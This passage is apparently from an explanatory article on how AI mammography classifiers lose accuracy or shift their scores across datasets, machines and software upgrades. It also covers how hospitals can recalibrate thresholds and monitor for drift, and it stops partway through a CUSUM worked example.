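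With Mammo-CLIP, the average F1 score was 0.73 on held-out images from the training dataset and 0.32 on the other datasets. The paper's text describes falls of up to 50%, but the fall from 0.73 to 0.32 is 56%. For breast density, which radiologists grade from A (mostly fat) to D (extremely dense), the score fell less, from 0.53 to 0.42.

The images cannot account for the whole fall in the diagnosis scores. The Iraqi dataset contains no benign cases, so a classifier trained on it could not learn to recognise them. The Lebanese dataset has only two malignant images. F1 scores also depend on how common each diagnosis is, so they can change even when a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

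In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained networks, again frozen, on three tasks. For each task, they trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others with suitable labels, 12 outside datasets in total. They measured performance with the AUC, which does not depend on prevalence. It fell by an average of 0.092 for both breast density and BI-RADS grade.

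For cancer, the average AUC was 0.017 higher on the outside datasets than on the Australian one used for training. But the outside average was only about 0.62, which puts the Australian average near 0.61. Both are little better than chance, so there was little accuracy to lose. The Australian dataset has only 234 cancers, and the outside datasets also define cancer differently. In the Vietnamese dataset it means the highest BI-RADS grade, and the 149 suspicious examinations from Newfoundland count as cancers too. Some outside datasets may also contain easier cases.

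Training on more mammograms did not reliably improve performance on outside data. The two best networks for cancer, MaMA and Mammo-FM, were trained on mammograms paired with text and reached AUCs of 0.718 and 0.714 on outside data. DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary pictures, reached 0.677. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on mammograms from one American dataset, its AUC fell to 0.626.

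Even in the best networks, the features of images from the same dataset clustered together. So a network's features can reflect which dataset an image came from, and the network can still work fairly well on other datasets. This becomes a problem when those traces of the source also predict the diagnosis in the training data.

All these experiments used frozen networks, so they measure only how useful the pretrained features are. A developer might get considerably better results by retraining the whole network on more cancers.

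### When pooling helps and when it harms

In the two-hospital example, the problem arose because A and B supplied different proportions of cancers. If each had supplied 500 cancers and 500 normal cases, recognising the hospital would not have helped the network. It would have had to rely on the real sign, and its AUC would have been 0.75 at A, B and the third hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested this with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network performed about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the AUC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

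Developers often create unequal mixes when they combine existing collections. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They measured accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each hospital and compared the lowest of the four results. Adding the second hospital's X-rays reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

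In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy changed as expected if the network was using the hospital as a shortcut. It improved for diseased patients at the hospital where disease was more common and for healthy patients at the other, and fell for everyone else. Extra data nearly always helped the network detect an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often made it worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely less on the hospital cue when the disease is easy to detect. They also tried discarding X-rays until both hospitals had the same share of disease. This often helped, but in some cases the result was worse than training on one hospital alone.

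Pooling looks better in Germani and colleagues' results. With Mammo-CLIP, a single classifier trained on all the datasets had an average F1 score of 0.65 for diagnosis, compared with 0.37 for the separate classifiers averaged over all the datasets. But the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the gain does not show how well the classifier would work at a new hospital. Part of the gain may also come from the classifier recognising the Lebanese images, which are mostly benign, so that guessing "benign" for them would usually be right.

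Germani and colleagues also tried training methods intended to reduce the effect of the source. Penalising features that reveal which dataset an image came from lowered the F1 score for diagnosis from 0.65 to 0.54, possibly because those features also carry information about disease when source and disease are linked. Giving extra weight to whichever dataset the classifier handles worst raised the score for breast density from 0.59 to 0.66 but lowered the score for diagnosis to 0.57.

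A different approach is to change the images. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, argue that manufacturers' processing styles can make pooled data worse than data from one site, and they use histogram matching to imitate those styles during training. The method takes an image from one dataset and a reference image from another, and ignores the black background in both. It then replaces each brightness value with the value that has the same rank in the reference. A pixel brighter than 60% of the breast tissue in its own image, for example, gets the brightness that exceeds 60% of the tissue in the reference. Finally, the method blends the result with the original:

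new image = α × matched image + (1 − α) × original image

Pan and colleagues used histogram matching to make four versions of each case, with α at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and used the same reference for both views of a breast. Training on the same anatomy in a range of styles weakens any link between brightness and the label. They trained the network to grade breast density on two new datasets with 1,067 patients in total, then tested it on two datasets not used in training. Histogram matching raised the AUC from 0.835 to 0.864 on one test dataset and from 0.817 to 0.861 on the other.

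The network design they used had reached AUCs above 0.95 in cross-validation within each of the new datasets, so a gap of roughly 0.1 remained. Matching brightness does little to remove differences in sharpness and noise, including the kind that revealed the labels in the Saudi dataset. The method was also tested on breast density, which depends heavily on brightness, so it may help less with classifying cancer. It also could not supply the normal cases missing from the outside data in the Newfoundland experiment. A developer who pools data needs both cancers and normal cases from every source, in similar proportions where possible.

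### Commercial systems

The research classifiers above were trained on a few hundred or, at most, a few thousand cancers. Commercial developers have more data. *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* reports that version 2.2 of the product MammoScreen was trained on over 300,000 mammograms, including 10,000 with proven cancer. At four images per mammogram, that is more than a million images. The mammograms came from five healthcare providers in Europe and were taken on machines from five manufacturers.

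Such systems can rank cases well at hospitals that are new to them. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these external validations in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. They ran version 2.8 of the commercial system Vara on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021, which its developers had not used for training. The AUC was 0.921 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. It ranged from 0.896 to 0.937 across the ten centres, and from 0.895 on GE machines to 0.927 on Siemens machines. Only one centre used Philips machines, so its AUC of 0.900 could reflect either the equipment or the centre. Hovda and colleagues note that another commercial system had reached about the same AUC as Vara, 0.93, on nearly the same Siemens examinations.

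Recognising the centre is unlikely to have inflated Vara's overall AUC, because the centres had similar cancer rates, between 4.9 and 6.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 examinations. The overall AUC also lies within the range for individual centres, whereas the combined AUC in the pneumonia study was well above that of either hospital. The Norwegian data cannot show whether Vara was less accurate in Norway than at the hospitals where it was trained, because there is no matching figure from those hospitals.

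Commercial systems differ from research networks in design as well as in the size of their training data, and the tests used different women and different definitions of cancer. These differences could each explain part of the gap between an AUC of 0.92 and the best research network's 0.72.

A threshold set elsewhere might not work in Norway, even if the classifier ranks examinations well there. Hovda and colleagues defined their thresholds as percentiles of the Norwegian scores. For example, flagging the 3% of examinations with the highest scores caught 81.5% of screen-detected cancers and 19.0% of interval cancers. If scores were generally higher in Norway, a fixed threshold would flag more women, but the study could not detect this because its thresholds moved with the scores.

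Google's mammography system had this problem in England. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, the system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the system needed a new threshold.

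## What happens when the mammography equipment or its software changes?

A hospital that replaces its mammography machine or upgrades the machine's software sometimes needs a new threshold, like the one Google's system needed in England. This can happen even when the hospital's patients haven't changed.

### How a machine shapes the image

X-rays pass through the breast and strike a detector, which converts them into an electrical signal and divides it into pixels. Pixel size varies between models. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023), Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared a Siemens and a Hologic machine whose detectors use the same material. The Siemens pixels are 85 micrometres apart and the Hologic pixels 70, so a speck of calcium 0.3 mm wide spans about 3.5 pixels on the Siemens machine and 4.3 on the Hologic.

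A higher X-ray dose makes the image less grainy. X-ray photons arrive at random, and the relative size of this variation falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Raising the dose by half therefore cuts the noise from this source by about 18% (1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82), although the longer exposure gives the woman more time to move and blur the image. The paddle that flattens the breast and the grid that absorbs scattered X-rays can also alter the image.

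The manufacturer's software then prepares the image for people to view, and may remove noise, sharpen edges and adjust the contrast. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies build their products for processed images mainly because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed version for long. The classifier therefore depends on choices that engineers made to suit radiologists, and those choices differ between manufacturers, hospitals and years.

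Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. Each of the seven models was in use with two to seven software versions and three to ten versions or settings of the image processing. Five centres had Fujifilm machines, and no two of them processed images the same way. Only 25 of the 75 Siemens machines used the standard dose, and some used 50% more. Among the Hologic machines that one physics department tested between 2011 and 2024, two to six software versions were in service at any one time. Mackenzie and colleagues did not run a classifier on any images, so their data show how common these differences are but not how much they affect a classifier's results.

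Training data tend to lag behind the machines in use, because developers need years to collect images and confirm which women stayed free of cancer. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) reports that one software configuration of an old Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, accounts for 45.8% of a dataset of about 40,000 mammography studies. Versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the software for a newer model, the Selenia Dimensions, account for 1.8% and 2.5%.

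Changes in how mammograms are taken may affect a classifier without affecting radiologists. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 screening mammograms, of which 324 led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. The classifier was an ensemble of models from the DREAM Challenge, a competition for mammography software. Each increase of one standard deviation in X-ray exposure lowered the ensemble's specificity by 4.5 percentage points but had no significant effect on radiologists. Stronger compression of the breast lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no significant effect on the ensemble.

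### How scores can move without changing their order

Suppose the scores of cancer-free women follow a bell curve, and the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve shifted 2.33 standard deviations higher, which gives an AUC of 0.95. A hospital sets its threshold 1.25 standard deviations above the average cancer-free score and screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The table shows the results if a software upgrade raises or lowers every score by 0.7 standard deviations and the hospital keeps its threshold.

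| | Before the upgrade | All scores higher | All scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cancers flagged, of 60 | 52 | 58 | 39 |
| Cancers missed | 8 | 2 | 21 |
| False alarms | 1,050 | 2,894 | 254 |
| Share of women flagged | 11.0% | 29.5% | 2.9% |

The shift in scores can differ from woman to woman. An upgrade could double some scores and barely change others, and the AUC would stay at 0.95 as long as the women's ranking stayed the same. In that case, a new threshold fully corrects the problem. In the example, moving the threshold by the same 0.7 standard deviations restores the values in the first column.

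Changing the threshold cannot correct a change in how the classifier ranks women. If the new image processing smoothed away fine calcifications, women whose cancer showed only as calcifications would score lower than healthy women, and the hospital could flag them only by flagging those healthy women too.

### A software upgrade in Grampian

The best-documented case comes from the screening service of NHS Grampian, in and around Aberdeen. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues tested whether Mia, a commercial classifier made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, would work there. Mia (version 2.0.1) scores each examination from 0 to 1, and the maker's preset threshold was 0.1117. Kheiron ran Mia on past mammograms without access to the women's diagnoses, and university researchers calculated the results.

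The full dataset had 55,916 screens from April 2016 to March 2019, including 450 cancers found at screening. All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the team knew of no differences between them. Mia's training data included images from Hologic machines, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions.

Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it flagged 26,671 of them (47.7%), while the service had recalled 5.0%. It flagged 438 of the 450 cancers, but only one in 61 flagged women had a cancer that the readers had found.

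The team sent Kheiron a separate set of 16,204 screens with outcomes, which Kheiron used to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938. The new threshold reduced the number of flags, but the monthly flag rate jumped on each of four machines, on different dates. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month on the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new one.

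The staggered dates make it hard to attribute the change to anything but the upgrades. Mia itself did not change during the study. The four upgrades took place between about September 2016 and May 2019, so a change in the women attending could explain the results only if it occurred at each machine in the month of its upgrade. The first human readers, who saw the same images, had monthly recall rates between 3.8% and 6.9% before the upgrades and between 2.5% and 7.9% after them. Their sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9% and their specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%.

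It is less clear which part of the upgrade caused the increase in recalls. Mackenzie and colleagues write that the upgrade changed image sharpness in a way people could hardly see. They identify the release as 1.10.0.412 and the increase as about fourfold, whereas the original paper reports version 1.8 and an increase of about threefold. Hologic's notes for release 1.10.0.412 list a higher dose for thinner breasts and an optional change to how the edge of the breast appears. Nobody seems to have tested these changes separately.

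The upgrade was only part of the problem. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens came after an upgrade. Even if Mia had flagged every one of those at the preset threshold, it would still have had to flag at least 36% of the earlier screens to reach its total. The preset threshold was therefore far too low for these machines from the start. Mia's earlier calibration had included the Lorad Selenia, the older Hologic model. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) reports that a different classifier generally gave higher scores to examinations from the Selenia Dimensions than from the older Hologic Selenia. That fits what happened in Grampian, though differences between the women could also have contributed.

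Kheiron finally calculated two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. Dividing each threshold by one minus itself converts them to odds of 0.37 and 0.76. The upgrade roughly doubled the odds of cancer that Mia gave to borderline images.

The team tested the new thresholds on the 45,444 screens not used to choose them. The table reports this test set and the full dataset separately because the paper's headline fall in recall, from 47.7% to 13.0%, compares a figure from one with a figure from the other.

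| | Preset threshold, full dataset | Preset threshold, test set | Two local thresholds, test set | First human reader, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 55,916 | 45,444 | 45,444 | 45,444 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 450 | 303 | 303 | 303 |
| Recall rate | 47.7% | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 97.3% | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.7% | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

On the test set, the local thresholds removed 16,033 flags, but Mia missed 21 cancers it would otherwise have flagged. Mia also flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers, all of which the readers had missed.

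A recall rate of 13.0% is still well above the 9% that UK standards allow after double reading and arbitration. Much of the excess comes from the rule that Kheiron used to pick the thresholds. It chose the score at which this quantity is smallest:

|sensitivity − 1 + (1 − specificity)|

The expression simplifies to the gap between sensitivity and specificity, so the rule selects the point where the two are equal. Almost every woman screened is free of cancer, so a specificity of about 88% leads to a recall rate of about 12% or 13%, regardless of image quality. A higher threshold would have brought Mia's recall rate closer to the human reader's, but Mia would have missed more cancers.

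The paper gives one AUC for both software versions together, so the evidence that the upgrade preserved Mia's ranking of cases is indirect. Unit 4 ran the new software for most of the three years, while Unit 3 ran the old software throughout. With thresholds matched to the software version, Mia flagged 26 of 31 cancers on Unit 4, with a specificity of 87.3%, and 86 of 95 on Unit 3, with a specificity of 88.7%. These results are consistent with a simple shift in scores, but 31 cancers are too few to rule out that the ranking also got somewhat worse.

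The study covered one classifier, one centre and a mostly white population. According to *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service*, the study's success led to GEMINI, the later study in which de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the machines.

### Equal AUCs on two makes of machine

An evaluation that compares only AUCs can miss a shift like the one in Grampian. Riveira-Martin and colleagues ran Transpara 1.6.0 on 17,777 screening examinations from one European institution, 12,125 taken on Siemens machines and 5,652 on Hologic. The AUC was 0.93 for Siemens and 0.92 for Hologic, and they concluded that Transpara's accuracy did not depend on the equipment.

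Transpara's median score was 5.83 on Siemens images and 4.86 on Hologic images. When only the top score counted as suspicious, its sensitivity was 90.1% and its specificity 86.4% on Siemens images, against 81.8% and 89.7% on Hologic images. The difference in sensitivity may be chance, since the Hologic group had only 33 cancers. The difference in specificity is far too large to be chance in groups of this size. It means a cancer-free woman was about a third more likely to get a false alarm if her mammogram was taken on a Siemens machine rather than a Hologic one.

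The two groups of women were similar in age and breast density. One group was much larger, which Riveira-Martin and colleagues suggest may explain the different medians, but unequal group sizes do not make medians differ. Transpara was trained on images from both makes, but its scores evidently still did not mean the same thing on every machine. The sensitivities leave out interval cancers because the data had no follow-up.

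### Three machines in one Swiss programme

In Grampian the scores rose, but Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that scores were too low on one machine. They ran ProFound AI 3.1, a commercial classifier from iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 from women aged 50 to 69 in the canton of St. Gallen. The mammograms came from six sites with three models of machine: the Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, the GE Senographe Pristina and the Philips MicroDose L50.

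ProFound scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. Even after Blum and colleagues adjusted for differences between the women in age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was their first screening, the mean score on Philips images was about 10 points lower than on the others.

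The study counted 130 cancers, 115 found at screening and 15 diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that readers had first judged unsuspicious. Across all the machines together, the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 23. The team then looked for the best threshold for each machine separately.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
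| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score of screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity of human double reading | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Share flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| **Machine's own threshold** | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Share flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
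| Specificity | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

With the common threshold, ProFound missed 12 of the 35 cancers imaged on the Philips machines. Radiologists had found all 12 at screening, so the signs were visible in the images. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 allowed ProFound to detect four of them. The separate thresholds also cut the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, mainly because the Siemens threshold rose, but ProFound then missed two more cancers on the Siemens machines.

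Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines was poor even with a separate threshold, and that some programmes may have to stop using a classifier on certain machines. Their data are much stronger evidence of a shift in scores than of a loss in the classifier's ability to rank cancers above other cases. The sensitivity of 77.1% is based on 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval (59.9% to 89.6%) includes the figure for Siemens. The threshold chosen using the Youden index also happened to give higher specificity on the Philips machines than on the other two. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips images, 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens, with widely overlapping intervals. An even lower threshold might have found more of the missed cancers with an acceptable increase in false alarms.

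However, the thresholds probably performed better in this study than they would in practice. The team chose and tested them on the same mammograms because there were too few cancers to split the data, and a threshold chosen to fit 35 cancers may work less well on new ones. Each site also had only one machine at a time, so differences between sites could explain part of any difference between machines.

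In the simulation, the team had ProFound act alone, treated every woman it flagged as recalled, and assumed that a recall would find any cancer present. However, iCAD intends the product to assist a radiologist reading the images.

The cause of the low scores remains uncertain. An iCAD executive told the team that the training set had about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Blum and colleagues favour the explanation that the set had too few Philips images. They also mention image processing, breast positioning and other technical differences in how the machines take the image.

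The same score means different things on Philips and Siemens machines. A score of 28 was typical of a screen-detected cancer on the Philips machines. On the Siemens machines, a quarter of all mammograms scored 21 or more, and 28 would be well below the Siemens threshold of 37. A radiologist who had learned the scale on Siemens images could easily mistake a typical cancer score from a Philips machine for a harmless result.

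### When the ranking changes too

Some equipment changes do change the order of the scores. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial falls in AUC when classifiers were tested on mammograms from scanners unlike those in their training data, and the size of the fall depended on the scanner. Riveira-Martin and colleagues may have seen a milder case. On the Hologic machines, Transpara's AUC was 0.85 for examinations with a lower dose and 0.96 for those with a higher dose. They describe the difference as not significant, although their confidence interval for it, 0.003 to 0.23, just excludes zero. Dose was also closely tied to breast thickness on these machines, and there were only 33 cancers in total, so this is weak evidence that dose affected performance.

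Mammography studies can rarely separate the effects of the machine from differences between patients, because researchers don't X-ray the same breast on several machines. Pathologists, however, can scan the same glass slide repeatedly. In *UWarp*, Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) scanned 50 breast cancer slides on five scanners and ran the same model on every scan. The model predicts from a biopsy whether chemotherapy will clear the tumour and gives a score from 0 to 1.

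Since the tissue was identical, any difference in the scores came from the scanning. For most pairs of scanners the slide scores agreed closely, with correlations of up to 0.95 and an average difference of 0.02. The exception was a scanner made by 3DHistech, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.71 with those from a Roche scanner and differed from them by 0.11 on average. A correlation that low suggests more than a uniform shift, so some patients probably changed places in the ranking. Scores from two sets of scans from the same Hamamatsu model, one at half the resolution of the other, also differed by 0.03 on average.

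Schieb and colleagues suggest that multiplying the scores by one constant and adding another might correct for a change of scanner. That could restore the scale of the scores, but not the patients' original ranking. The study measured only whether the scores agreed, so it does not show how many predictions became wrong. Most of its authors work for Ummon HealthTech, a company in the field.

### Which failures staff would notice

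If a hospital in Grampian had used Mia at the preset threshold, staff would have known within days that something was wrong, because a second reader that flags nearly half of all women leaves other physicians with many disagreements to settle. The smaller increase after the upgrade would also have doubled or tripled the number of flags each month. Some women might have had unnecessary tests before anyone acted, but the extra work would have given staff a reason to look for the cause.

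Scores that are too low can go unnoticed because they create no extra work. On the Philips machines in St. Gallen, ProFound flagged 5.0% of mammograms at the common threshold. Radiologists had sent 8.2% of the mammograms from those machines to a consensus conference and recalled 3.7% of the women. A manager might therefore have taken the 5.0% as a sign that the classifier was working unusually well. The 12 cancers it missed were spread over two years, or about one every two months.

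Radiologists who read every mammogram without seeing the score can still find such a cancer, as they did in St. Gallen. If they miss it and it is found later, the hospital learns of the error only if someone looks up the old mammogram's score and connects it with the machine. Blum and colleagues write that neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed so much between machines.

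Hospitals can report bad images, but only if someone notices the problem. In August 2024, Hologic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) warned customers that two new releases of its mammography software could produce blurry images when used with C-View, a program that builds a two-dimensional image. The company had received eight complaints. In Grampian, the readers performed as well after the upgrade as before it, so they would have had no reason to report a problem.

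## How can a hospital detect drift and correct for it?

A hospital can test a classifier on its own mammograms before the scores affect anyone's care. In a silent run, the classifier scores the images but the readers don't see the scores. Current images show how many women the classifier would flag on each machine, but not how many cancers it would catch, because nobody yet knows which women have cancer. Past images with known outcomes can show how many it would catch, but they may come from machines the hospital has since replaced or upgraded.

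### How many cancers a local test needs

Threshold recalibration means choosing a new decision threshold from local data while leaving the model unchanged. To know what sensitivity the new threshold gives, the hospital needs cancers. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of those in the test. The simplest 95% confidence interval is:

sensitivity ± 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of cancers)

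With 30 cancers, this gives 90% plus or minus 10.7 percentage points, so the upper limit is above 100%. The exact binomial method avoids this problem. Its lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a result this good or better would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true sensitivity at which a result this bad or worse would occur 2.5% of the time.

| | 30 cancers | 300 cancers |
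|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 27 | 270 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Simple 95% interval | 79.3% to 100.7% | 86.6% to 93.4% |
| Exact 95% interval | 73.5% to 97.9% | 86.0% to 93.2% |
| Women screened, at 6 cancers per 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

A test with 30 cancers can't reliably distinguish a classifier that misses 25% of cancers from one that misses 2.5%. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need five years to collect 300 cancers, and longer if it uses separate cancers to choose the threshold and to test it.

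Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. With 5,000 cancer-free women, a specificity of 90% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. A hospital can therefore set a threshold that gives a manageable number of flags long before it knows how many cancers that threshold would miss.

If the hospital wants the classifier to file low-scoring mammograms as normal, it also needs to know what share of them would be cancers. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) calculate a one-sided 99% upper limit for this share, also with the exact binomial method. If 1,000 filed examinations contain no cancers, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/1000), or about 4.6 per 1,000. That is not far below the rate among all screened women, so 1,000 examinations without a cancer are weak evidence that filing them is safe. The calculation must count each woman once, because counting her four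 images separately would make the sample look four times as large without adding independent evidence.

### Calibrating on the wrong women or machines

A large local sample can still give the wrong threshold if the women and machines in it differ from those the classifier will be used with. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, using three unnamed classifiers on mammograms from three Swedish regions. The dataset had 7,790 examinations from women with cancer and 38,509 from healthy women.

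The team chose two thresholds for each classifier, first using representative data and then using deliberately skewed samples. They chose each threshold so that the classifier would detect as many cancers per 1,000 women as double reading had. They then compared the results of the two thresholds on the population where the classifier would be used.

The manufacturer of the machine mattered most. Applying a threshold chosen on Philips images to GE images reduced cancer detections by 13% to 33%, depending on the classifier, and false alarms by 39% to 78%. Applying a GE threshold to Philips images raised detections by 11% to 33% and false alarms by 63% to 442%, which at the upper end means flagging more than five times as many healthy women.

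The Philips machines needed the higher thresholds here, whereas in St. Gallen, with a different classifier, they needed the lowest. A hospital therefore can't apply a correction for a make of machine from a study of another classifier. Even the two Swedish regions that used GE machines had significantly different AUCs. Schurz and colleagues think this probably reflects differences in machine models and software versions.

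The age of the women used to set the threshold also mattered. A threshold chosen only on women in their forties raised false alarms in the whole screening population by 130% to 232%, because the classifiers were less accurate in this age group and needed a low threshold to match the readers' detection rate.

Some of the smaller effects are less convincing. Leaving out women with the densest breasts, about 3% of the healthy group, appeared to raise false alarms by 27% to 35%, but most of this increase comes from how the team set the thresholds. They fixed the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women, but the share of women with cancer differed slightly between the weighted samples. The threshold for the reduced sample therefore had to reach a sensitivity of 58%, against 54% for the representative one. The same problem probably inflates some of the results for age, but it is too small to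 explain the results for different makes of machine.

The length of follow-up also affects the threshold. When Schurz and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, double reading had a sensitivity of 93%. With 36 months it was 54%, because the longer period adds many cancers that the readers had not caught. A hospital that sets the threshold to match its readers' 12-month sensitivity will therefore need a very high sensitivity from the classifier and get many false alarms. Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months, but they had to leave out their most recent mammograms to do this. If a hospital replaced a machine last year, none of the women imaged on the new one has three years of follow-up.

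To save computing time and storage, the team used all 867 cancer examinations from 2017 and five healthy examinations for each, then weighted the healthy ones to restore the true proportions. These 5,201 examinations gave statistically similar results to the full set of about 40,900. The method does not reduce the number of cancers needed.

### Simulating a machine the hospital doesn't have yet

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* proposes a way to predict how a classifier will perform on a new scanner. The researchers train a network to compress each mammogram into a set of numbers and rebuild the image from those numbers and the name of the scanner. They then compress an image from one scanner and rebuild it with the name of another. Ideally, the result shows the breast as the second scanner would have imaged it. The network needs example images from the second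 scanner, but not their diagnoses.

For mammography, the team trained nine classifiers on images from the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and compared the predicted change in AUC with the real change on three other scanners. The predicted change was in the right direction in 96% of the 27 comparisons and had a correlation of 0.69 with the real change. Simpler tests, such as blurring images or changing their brightness, suggested almost no loss of performance.

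Performance generally fell on the other scanners, so a method that always predicted a fall would also have done well, which makes the 96% less impressive. Predicting the size of the fall is harder, and the results were mixed. On the Clearview CSm, the average error in AUC was 0.003, compared with 0.013 for the best of the simpler tests. On the Senograph 2000D, it was 0.031 compared with 0.033, so the method was hardly better.

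These classifiers graded breast density. A cancer classifier may depend on calcifications a fraction of a millimetre wide, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rebuilt images preserve them. The experiment also measured only the AUC, which stays the same when all scores rise by the same amount. For now, a hospital could use such a test to compare products before buying one, but not to set a threshold.

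### Why outcomes come too late

The most direct way to detect drift would be to count the cancers the classifier misses. At a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year, about five of the women screened each month have cancer. If the classifier's sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%, the number missed would rise from about one every two months to just over one a month. The hospital would need many months to distinguish that rise from chance. Some of the missed cancers would also be found only two or three years later, as interval cancers.

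Transpara's scores are available on the day of the mammogram. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* notes that its maker calibrates it to give each of its ten scores to roughly 10% of examinations, so a hospital could watch for departures from that pattern. The hospital would need its own baseline, though, because the actual shares can differ from 10%. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Transpara version 1.7 gave a score of 1 to 12.2% of Norwegian examinations and a score of 2 to 5.0%.

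The hospital should track the classifier's results separately for each imaging machine. If the share of women flagged rises from 10% to 20% on one of five equally busy machines and stays at 10% on the others, the overall rate rises only to 12%. Comparing machines also helps find the cause. A change on one machine points to a problem with that machine, while a change on all of them on the same day points to the classifier or to a software upgrade installed everywhere. A gradual change on all of them may mean that the mix of women attending has changed.

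Disagreements between the classifier and the readers are another early sign of drift. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends tracking them, along with the classifier's performance on different scanners and image-processing software. The most useful disagreements are probably those where readers recall a woman despite a low score. If the biopsy finds cancer, the hospital knows within weeks that the classifier missed it. This works best when readers form their opinion before they see the score, and it can't work for mammograms that no human reads.

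Hospitals get little help setting a rule for when to act on these signals. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a literature review, found that public agencies stress the importance of monitoring but give little or no guidance on which methods to use.

### Adding up small deviations

One suitable method is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to notice when a production process goes off target. It adds up small deviations from the normal level, so that a modest but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, give the formulas for a chart that watches for changes in both directions:

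upper sum today = max(0, upper sum yesterday + x − μ − K)

lower sum today = max(0, lower sum yesterday + μ − K − x)

In these formulas, x is today's value and μ is the normal average. The formulas subtract K each time to allow for ordinary variation. The chart gives an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit, H. Users usually set K and H as multiples, k and h, of the normal standard deviation.

Suppose a machine images 225 women a week and the classifier normally flags 10% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 225), or two percentage points. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, K is one percentage point and H is eight. The machine gets a software upgrade at the start of week 4.

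| Week | Share flagged | Upper sum | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 14% | 4 | 0 |
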